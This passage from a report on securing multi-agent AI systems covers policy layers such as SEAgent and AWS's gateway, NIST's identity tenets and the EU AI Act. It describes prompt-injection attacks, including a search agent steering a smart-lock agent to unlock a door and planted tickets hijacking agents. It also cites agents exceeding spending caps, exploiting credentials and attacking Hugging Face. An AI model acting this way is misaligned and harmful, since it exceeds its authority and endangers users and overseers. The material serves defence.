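SEAgent first labels each agent as "trusted" or "unfiltered", which means unverified. It labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and how private and reliable its results are. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, it compares the path to that tool with its rules. One rule says, in effect:

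unfiltered agent → any number of steps → tool of more than low sensitivity: deny

The path in the demonstration is

search agent → smart lock agent → unlock door.

It matches the rule, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user. Passing the request through more agents would not help the attacker, because the rule covers any number of steps.

This rule would not apply if the search agent were trusted and the instruction came from a web page. Another rule covers that case by blocking sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside information. But it would presumably also block a legitimate request to unlock the door once the courier's website says a parcel has arrived. SEAgent tracks that the web page came before the action, but not whether the page supplied a fact or gave an order.

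Two design choices limit how strictly SEAgent enforces policy. It allows any action that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap. It also lets a company set a rule to ask the user instead of blocking the action. The user can then choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception that overrides the original rule.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working memory after each user request. Otherwise, one web search in the morning could block sensitive actions for the rest of the day. If a later request depends on an earlier result, a language model selects the relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent restores their connections in the graph.

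### SEAgent's protection and cost

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two of the collections of attacks that Muruaga also used.

| Attack | Success against an unprotected agent | Success against SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: planted text in a tool's result | 7% to 46%, depending on the type of harm | 0% |
| InjecAgent: planted text in a database that the agent consults | 50% to 80% | 0% |
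| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1% | 0% |

These zeros depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people then checked. All of them come from tests with a single agent. Ji and colleagues found no large collection of attacks between agents, so the evidence that SEAgent stops such attacks is the smart lock demonstration.

SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in a set of ordinary ones, both of which needed three or more tools. In each, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to save health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant an instruction there and SEAgent would let it through.

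The policy checks took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, but on short tasks the memory component increased the text the model processed by about a third, and the time per task rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. Ji and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy, from 73.0% to 68.3%, as modest, but accuracy on tasks with two tools fell much more, from 74.4% to 50.0%.

In longer tasks with several agents, the memory component reduced the text processed by 32% and 39% in the two settings tested, because agents no longer carried their full history. But the researchers did not label the tools or enforce any rules in these tests, so a company can't tell from the results how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation in a team of agents.

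### Tested results and designs

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest layer, which would combine permissions, approvals, data protection and compliance. Its policies can return "allow", "deny" or "approve", and industries can share ready-made packs of rules. In an example for a gas terminal, an agent may stop a transfer as soon as validated sensors detect a leak, but a control room supervisor must approve the restart. This is a sensible way to require approval without delaying the safe action, although it is only an example policy.

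UPA also goes further than Joshi and colleagues' prototype by carrying out obligations in its own software instead of leaving them to the agent. But a mandatory obligation can hold up the work if the service behind it fails, and carrying one out can be slow. In one test, a tool that finds and removes personal data added about 2.4 seconds to a decision that otherwise took a fraction of a millisecond.

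Each of these three systems has a working prototype, but much of what its developers propose is untested.

| System | What its developers tested | What they assume or have yet to build |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues' deontic policies | Decisions took less than 10 milliseconds on one computer | Real checks of signed credentials, which the prototype simulates |
| Faramesh | Half of decisions took 2.2 milliseconds or less, and all 200 simulated failures led to "deny" or "defer" | Every tool obeys the layer's decisions |
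| UPA | All 9 basic cases gave the expected answer, as did 94.1% of 1,400 scenarios | Several copies that stay consistent, and rules for delegation between agents |

Fatmi works for Faramesh Labs, and Raghav and colleagues work for SuperAgentX AI, so they all have an interest in the results. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without a permit. The test tool already required permits, so this shows only that the check works where a company has installed it. Fatmi also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, which seems to contradict that result. Coverage is defined as the share of attempts that did not run without a valid permit, so about 7 in 10,000 would have run without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, so those 7 may include attempts that the tool rejected.

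UPA's 94.1% accuracy means it got about 83 of the 1,400 scenarios wrong. How serious these errors are depends on whether UPA refused something harmless or allowed something harmful, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. Errors could come from the language model that UPA uses to translate plain-language requests into the policy engine's input format. If the model translates "delete" as "read", the engine will apply its rules correctly to the wrong action. Raghav and colleagues tested this translation on one example and say it needs broader testing.

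### Two commercial platforms

Companies can already buy policy layers. AWS made its version available to all customers on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It places a gateway between agents and tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the gateway checks each request against the company's rules and logs every decision. The rules can depend on the user's identity and the details of the call. Staff can write them in Cedar or describe them in English for the service to translate. The service then looks for translated rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

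A valid rule can still differ from what its author meant. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement lets only John process refunds, up to and including $500. But the Cedar rule requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification puts the checks in the software that runs the agent. A manifest file lists which policy applies at each of up to eight points, including before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final answer. At each point, the agent's software supplies the context, and the policy engine returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate". The agent's software then has to carry out that decision.

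Microsoft's approach can catch problems that never reach a tool, such as confidential text in a final answer. AWS's gateway sits outside the agent's code, so rewriting the agent does not remove the check. But the gateway controls only requests that pass through it.

A policy written for one platform will generally need changes before it works on the other. Microsoft's example for the specification uses Rego, whereas AWS accepts Cedar and Dogwood, a newer language that extends Cedar. Microsoft's wider toolkit also accepts Cedar, so a simple Cedar rule is the most likely to transfer. But John's refund rule refers to an AWS user type and to one gateway in one AWS account. According to AWS's *Policy Integration Examples*, the action's name must also consist of two other names joined by three underscores. A developer would have to replace all of these and could keep only the logic, such as the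 limit on the amount.

Microsoft calls its manifest portable in the sense that the same file gives the same decision in different programming languages and frameworks. For instance, Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an adapter that applies the Microsoft toolkit's rules in the Strands framework. A company can therefore change frameworks and keep its rules, as long as it also keeps Microsoft's toolkit.

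### Limits that depend on earlier actions

Standard Cedar rules consider only the current request, as AWS notes. This is enough for "no payment above $20" but not for the $40 quarterly cap that Ma and colleagues' agents exceeded through individually permitted payments. To enforce the cap, the policy layer must know what the customer has already received. It should permit a new payment *x* only if

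*P* + *A* + *x* ≤ 40,

where *P* is the total already paid this quarter and *A* is the total approved but not yet paid.

*A* matters when agents act at the same time. Suppose the customer has received $25 and two agents each request $15. If the layer checks both requests before recording either, each appears to bring the total to exactly $40, so the layer approves both and the customer ends up with $55. Parallel calls from several agents can defeat a rule that works when calls arrive one at a time (InfoQ, 2026). The layer has to reserve the first $15 before it checks the second request, and release the money if the payment fails.

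AWS added Dogwood for rules of this kind. A Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an agent does something, or keep a running total within a budget. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only the history of one "policy session". If a customer receives $20 in each of three sessions in a quarter, each session's total is $20, although the customer has received $60. To enforce a quarterly cap, the payment system still needs its own record of each customer's total.

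Microsoft's specification stores no history, so the agent's software must supply earlier actions with each request. If the software leaves out a payment, the policy cannot count it. SEAgent records where information has travelled within a request, but not how much money the agents have spent.

Rules about past events also have drawbacks. According to InfoQ, AWS acknowledges that Dogwood has to store those events, that checks can take longer as the record grows, and that Cedar's formal analysis tools don't work on such rules. A company should therefore use these rules only for limits that need them. Adding them gradually is easy because every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

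### Should one layer govern every agent?

A central layer lets a company change a rule once and apply it to every agent. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that closed a deal after its manager had lowered the purchase limit. A layer that checked each purchase against the current limit would have stopped the deal and logged which version of the limit applied. If an attacker took over the agent, security staff could block it at every connected tool with one change instead of asking each tool's owner to act.

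Because every agent connects to the same layer, one failure affects all of them. If the layer works 99.9% of the time and all requests are blocked while it is down, every agent stops for about nine hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours). Most office work can wait that long, but a plant would need conventional controls to take over. Running several copies of the layer reduces the downtime, but cancelling a permission then takes full effect only after every copy receives the change.

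With central rules, a careless administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's password, could also change what every agent may do. Requiring a second person to approve changes would help. Departments may also need rules that a central team doesn't know enough to write. Joshi and colleagues want a department to be able to add to the company's rules without overriding them, but describe a formal procedure for this as an open problem.

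Another weakness is that the layer has no record of agents that nobody has connected to it. For example, an employee might give a personal agent a password for the customer database. If only the gateway holds the credentials for important tools, an unregistered agent can't use those tools, but it can still send an outside service any document the employee can open.

These problems are reasons for a single company to build the layer carefully, not to let each team write its own rules. The company can write the rules centrally, run the checks in several places close to the tools, and start by checking actions that are hard to undo.

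A central layer has much less effect between companies. A buyer's layer can control what its purchasing agent tells a supplier's agent, but not what the supplier does with the information. If the buyer requires the supplier to delete the buyer's price limits after 30 days, it has to trust the supplier to do so. Joshi and colleagues suggest that systems issue signed receipts when they fulfil an obligation. This would work across organisations only if both trust the same source of digital signatures. The supplier could still hold another copy, because a receipt would prove only that its system reported the deletion.

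## NIST's agent identity programme and the law around it

A buyer and a supplier can check each other's agents only if they agree on how to identify an agent and describe its authority. NIST, the US standards institute, is working towards common methods, but it cannot require private companies to adopt them.

In February 2026, NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In January, CAISI had asked the public about threats to agents and ways to test their security. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), another part of NIST, ran a separate consultation on agent identity.

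For that consultation, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed building working examples from existing standards and commercial products. It suggested three uses for agents within an organisation: office work, security analysis, and software development. The initial work would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover an environment like Moltbook.

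The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST used them for two posts, one on 27 August about common mistakes and one on 27 October setting out ten design tenets. The newer texts use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the government's term for AI.

### What the tenets require

NIST's tenets cover both companies' and consumers' agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An organisation should decide how strictly to apply them based on the risk of the agent's transactions, where the agent operates, and which tools and data it can use. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

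An agent needs its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, warns that users commonly give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell whether the user or the agent acted. Companies can already use SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues also suggest using SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, to create and remove agents' identities.

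Consumers' agents are harder to identify. A shop has little control over a customer's agent, and if the agent uses the customer's login, the shop may mistake it for the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is exploring credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. If a company's assistant starts a new helper for every email, permanent identities would leave thousands of unused accounts. Temporary identities would avoid this, but the company would need to link each one to the assistant to notice that its helpers kept making the same mistake.

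A company should be able to trace an agent to whoever launched it. OAuth lets a user delegate access without sharing a password. Transaction Tokens, a newer specification, are designed to carry information about the original request through a chain of services, so that each handoff can narrow the authority. Booth and colleagues asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action and how to connect its identity to a person's. In the bank example, the payment system needed this connection to detect that both the proposal and the approval came from the clerk.

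An agent should have only the access it needs, only for as long as it needs it, and the company should be able to withdraw that access. OAuth supports short-lived tokens, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission for a specific payment instead of a general right to make payments.

NIST says that not every organisation limits access to the times when someone needs it. Agents make this harder because developers can't always predict what a task will require. Tight permissions may not be enough, since an agent can find an abandoned credential or exploit a vulnerability, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

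**Decisions outside the model.** The tenets separate what an agent may do from what its model decides to try. They also call for deterministic access decisions, so that the same request, facts and policy always give the same answer. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, gives tools a standard way to request decisions from an external policy engine. Booth and colleagues also consider Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a graph and can update permissions after an event.

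The policy engine still needs the right information. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should decide how sensitive data is once an agent has combined it from several sources. For example, an employee may be allowed to see a team's total salary budget and a list of its members. If the team has only one member, an agent that combines the two reveals that person's salary.

Respondents to CAISI's separate consultation also supported external checks, with Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all calling for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Other respondents cited attacks that adapted to defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks and got past them more than 90% of the time. This figure comes from deliberate attacks, so it does not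 predict how often ordinary use will go wrong.

SpruceID, a company that responded to the identity consultation, compares prompt injection to attempts to fool a biometric scanner, which designers expect and counter with several layers of protection.

**Tamper-evident records.** An agent's actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter, so that an investigator can establish who authorised them. Booth and colleagues want logs to cover an agent's intent as well as its actions. It is fairly simple to record that an agent called a payment tool, but the model's written explanation of why may be wrong. Their list of candidate standards includes none specifically for tamper-evident logs.

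The tenets recommend human approval when the stakes are high, but not for every action, because asking for it every time would make it less effective.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, which NIST calls "consent fatigue", occurs when people receive so many requests that they start approving them without reading. NIST compares it to an attack in which a criminal who has a victim's password sends repeated sign-in requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent that keeps stopping for permission gets its user into the habit of approving requests unread, even without an attacker.

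NIST warns that too many approvals weaken the accountability they are supposed to provide. Suppose an AI office assistant asks an employee for approval 120 times a day. Checking each request carefully for 30 seconds would take the employee an hour. Clicking "allow" after two seconds would take only four minutes a day, and the log would look the same.

An agent can also ask a user for information it should not have. MCP has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from a user during a task. An agent can use it to clarify an ambiguous instruction, but also to request a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. NIST notes that MCP warns against using the feature to request sensitive information.

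AI companies are developing an alternative called a "flight plan", which the user approves before the agent starts. For the office assistant, the plan might be to read one report and send a summary to three named people. The employee would see a new request only if the assistant tried to add a recipient or open another file, and would have more reason to read it. @IT, a Japanese technology site, concludes that companies should define an agent's permitted actions in advance and stop it when it goes beyond them.

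A plan can still be too broad or too long for the user to check. NIST says there may be no standards for handling approvals, so companies will have to test their own designs. They could occasionally include a harmless request that users should refuse and count how often users approve it.

### What NIST has yet to deliver

The tenets are design principles, so a company cannot install them or certify a product against them. NIST plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide in its SP 1800 series. The guide will include example systems, build instructions and lessons from laboratory work.

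The project was still at an early stage in the autumn. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has published a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback continuously. It has not yet published a draft project description, which would define the demonstration.

The guide will be voluntary. Following it will not prove that a system is safe, because NIST leaves each organisation to assess its own risks. The programme may still influence purchases if customers start asking suppliers whether their agents meet the tenets.

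### Singapore's framework and the OWASP list

Singapore had published broader advice before NIST's tenets. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is also voluntary. It asks organisations to:

- assess and limit risks before deployment, including by restricting an agent's tools and data;
- make people meaningfully accountable, with human approval at important points;
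- use technical controls throughout an agent's life, including testing and monitoring;
- give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

Singapore's framework focuses more than NIST's programme on how managers, developers, suppliers and users should divide responsibility, while NIST's programme covers in more detail the standards that could be used to prove an agent's identity and authority. The two complement each other because a company needs to know both which manager is responsible for an agent and how its software will enforce that manager's decisions.

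The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025 by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), instead lists risks that developers can use to plan tests. The examples below come from cases described in earlier sections.

| OWASP risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A planted support ticket redirects a ServiceNow agent |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | A finance agent pays an attacker's invoice |
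| Identity and privilege abuse | An outsider impersonates a ServiceNow administrator |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | ClawHub distributes malicious skills |
| Unexpected code execution | A planted Moltbook post could lead agents to run commands |
| Memory and context poisoning | Ash saves a link to rules that an attacker can change |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A search agent asks a smart lock agent to open the door |
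| Cascading failures | A false accusation spreads from one agent to others |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A manager pays a bill because an agent wrongly reports it as overdue |
| Rogue agents | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |

The list helps a team spot threats it has overlooked, but it does not measure how common each one is. Its categories also overlap. The ServiceNow ticket hijacked an agent's goal and led it to misuse its tools, so a company counting incidents by category could count this one twice.

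The list includes less about rules that agents break together when no attacker is involved, such as the compensation cap in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Developers therefore also need tests for limits that apply to a whole team of agents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Unlike these documents, the EU AI Act is binding. It regulates AI systems mainly by their use, and the 2024 text does not define "agent" or "multi-agent system". A company therefore has to establish what its agents are used for before it can tell which duties apply.

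The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. An EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties, according to the National Law Review.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models, and manage systemic risks from the most powerful ones | Model developers | 2 August 2025 |
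| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight for listed high-risk uses | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
| Meet high-risk requirements for AI in certain regulated products | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

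A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The provider of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically, allow effective human oversight and resist attempts to manipulate it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

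Some of these duties address the problems NIST describes. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to recognise their tendency to rely too much on its output, which is relevant to approval fatigue. Logs kept for six months would also still have existed when OpenAI notified the Australian government, 84 days after the Medicare intrusion. But the Act does not specifically require an agent to pass on narrower authority when it delegates a task, so a company could keep complete records and still let its agents share one broad credential.

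Many office deployments will fall outside the high-risk rules. The agents in the bank example paid suppliers and did not assess anyone's creditworthiness, so their work would probably not count as high-risk. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI does not require an agent to identify itself to another company's software. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to these agents.

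### When several providers' agents combine

Suppose an employer uses three agents to hire staff. One, from a specialist supplier, scores applications. A second schedules interviews, and a general-purpose assistant from a third supplier coordinates the work.

The scoring agent's supplier is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is that system's deployer. The scheduling agent may not be high-risk if it only books times. But if the employer tells the general-purpose assistant to combine the scores with its own assessment and rank the applicants, the employer may have changed the assistant's intended purpose. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The employer would then have to meet the provider's duties, including technical documentation and an assessment before use, although it did not build the assistant.

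The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of any AI systems, tools or components integrated into it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Many free and open-source components are exempt, so a provider could have to inspect an open-source agent framework without a contractual promise of help.

This works best when the provider chooses its suppliers beforehand. If the scoring agent finds another company's agent during a task and uses it to check a qualification, the two companies may have no agreement. It can also be unclear whether the second agent is now part of the high-risk system or a separate service. Regulators could clarify this, but an employer can avoid much of the problem by allowing only agents from suppliers it has contracts with.

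The Act divides duties, but who must pay for harm depends on other laws and contracts. An EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and can make several businesses jointly responsible to an injured person. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive protects individuals, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws or a contract.

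### Whether to set standards now

Companies have good reason to want common standards soon, because they are already deploying agents. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* describes firms struggling to govern them because neutral guidance is scarce. If every company identifies agents in its own way, connecting two companies' systems later will be expensive. A common standard would also help small customers that cannot negotiate their own security terms with large suppliers.

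An early standard can also preserve a poor design. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build identity systems, told CAISI that people expect detailed results from identity and access infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". The company TinyFish predicts in its newsletter that NIST's definitions will become compliance language, procurement requirements and product categories. Companies would then have a reason to meet a definition even if a later attack showed it was too narrow.

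Suppliers may also try to steer a standard towards products they already sell. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Okta and Twilio were among the respondents that wanted agents to have their own identities. Their advice is sensible, but NIST should also test designs from organisations that do not sell identity systems.

NIST argues that agents can build on established identity standards. In a comment on NIST's August post, someone from Hushmesh, a company with a competing approach, objects that this is inadequate across organisations. Anyone who accepts an outside agent also depends on the security of the company that runs it, including its administrators and how it protects its keys, and a valid identity does not show whether that company is secure.

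This objection is a good reason not to treat identity as proof of safety, but companies can still use existing standards for the many agents they run themselves. A company that replaces shared passwords with separate, short-lived credentials for each agent will benefit even if the format for cross-company delegation changes.

NIST could reduce the risk by specifying the results that systems must achieve before it settles on a token format. For instance, a test could require a payment tool to refuse any action outside the original user's authority, however many agents passed on the request. Developers could then compete to pass the test with different designs. The demonstrations should also include agents from at least two companies, with one company withdrawing its permission halfway through a task, because the hardest part of the problem does not arise when one laboratory controls every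 agent and tool.

Changes in vocabulary could slow international agreement. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. NIST can limit this by tying its requirements to what a system does, such as making a payment or delegating a task, so they mean the same thing whatever a government calls the technology.
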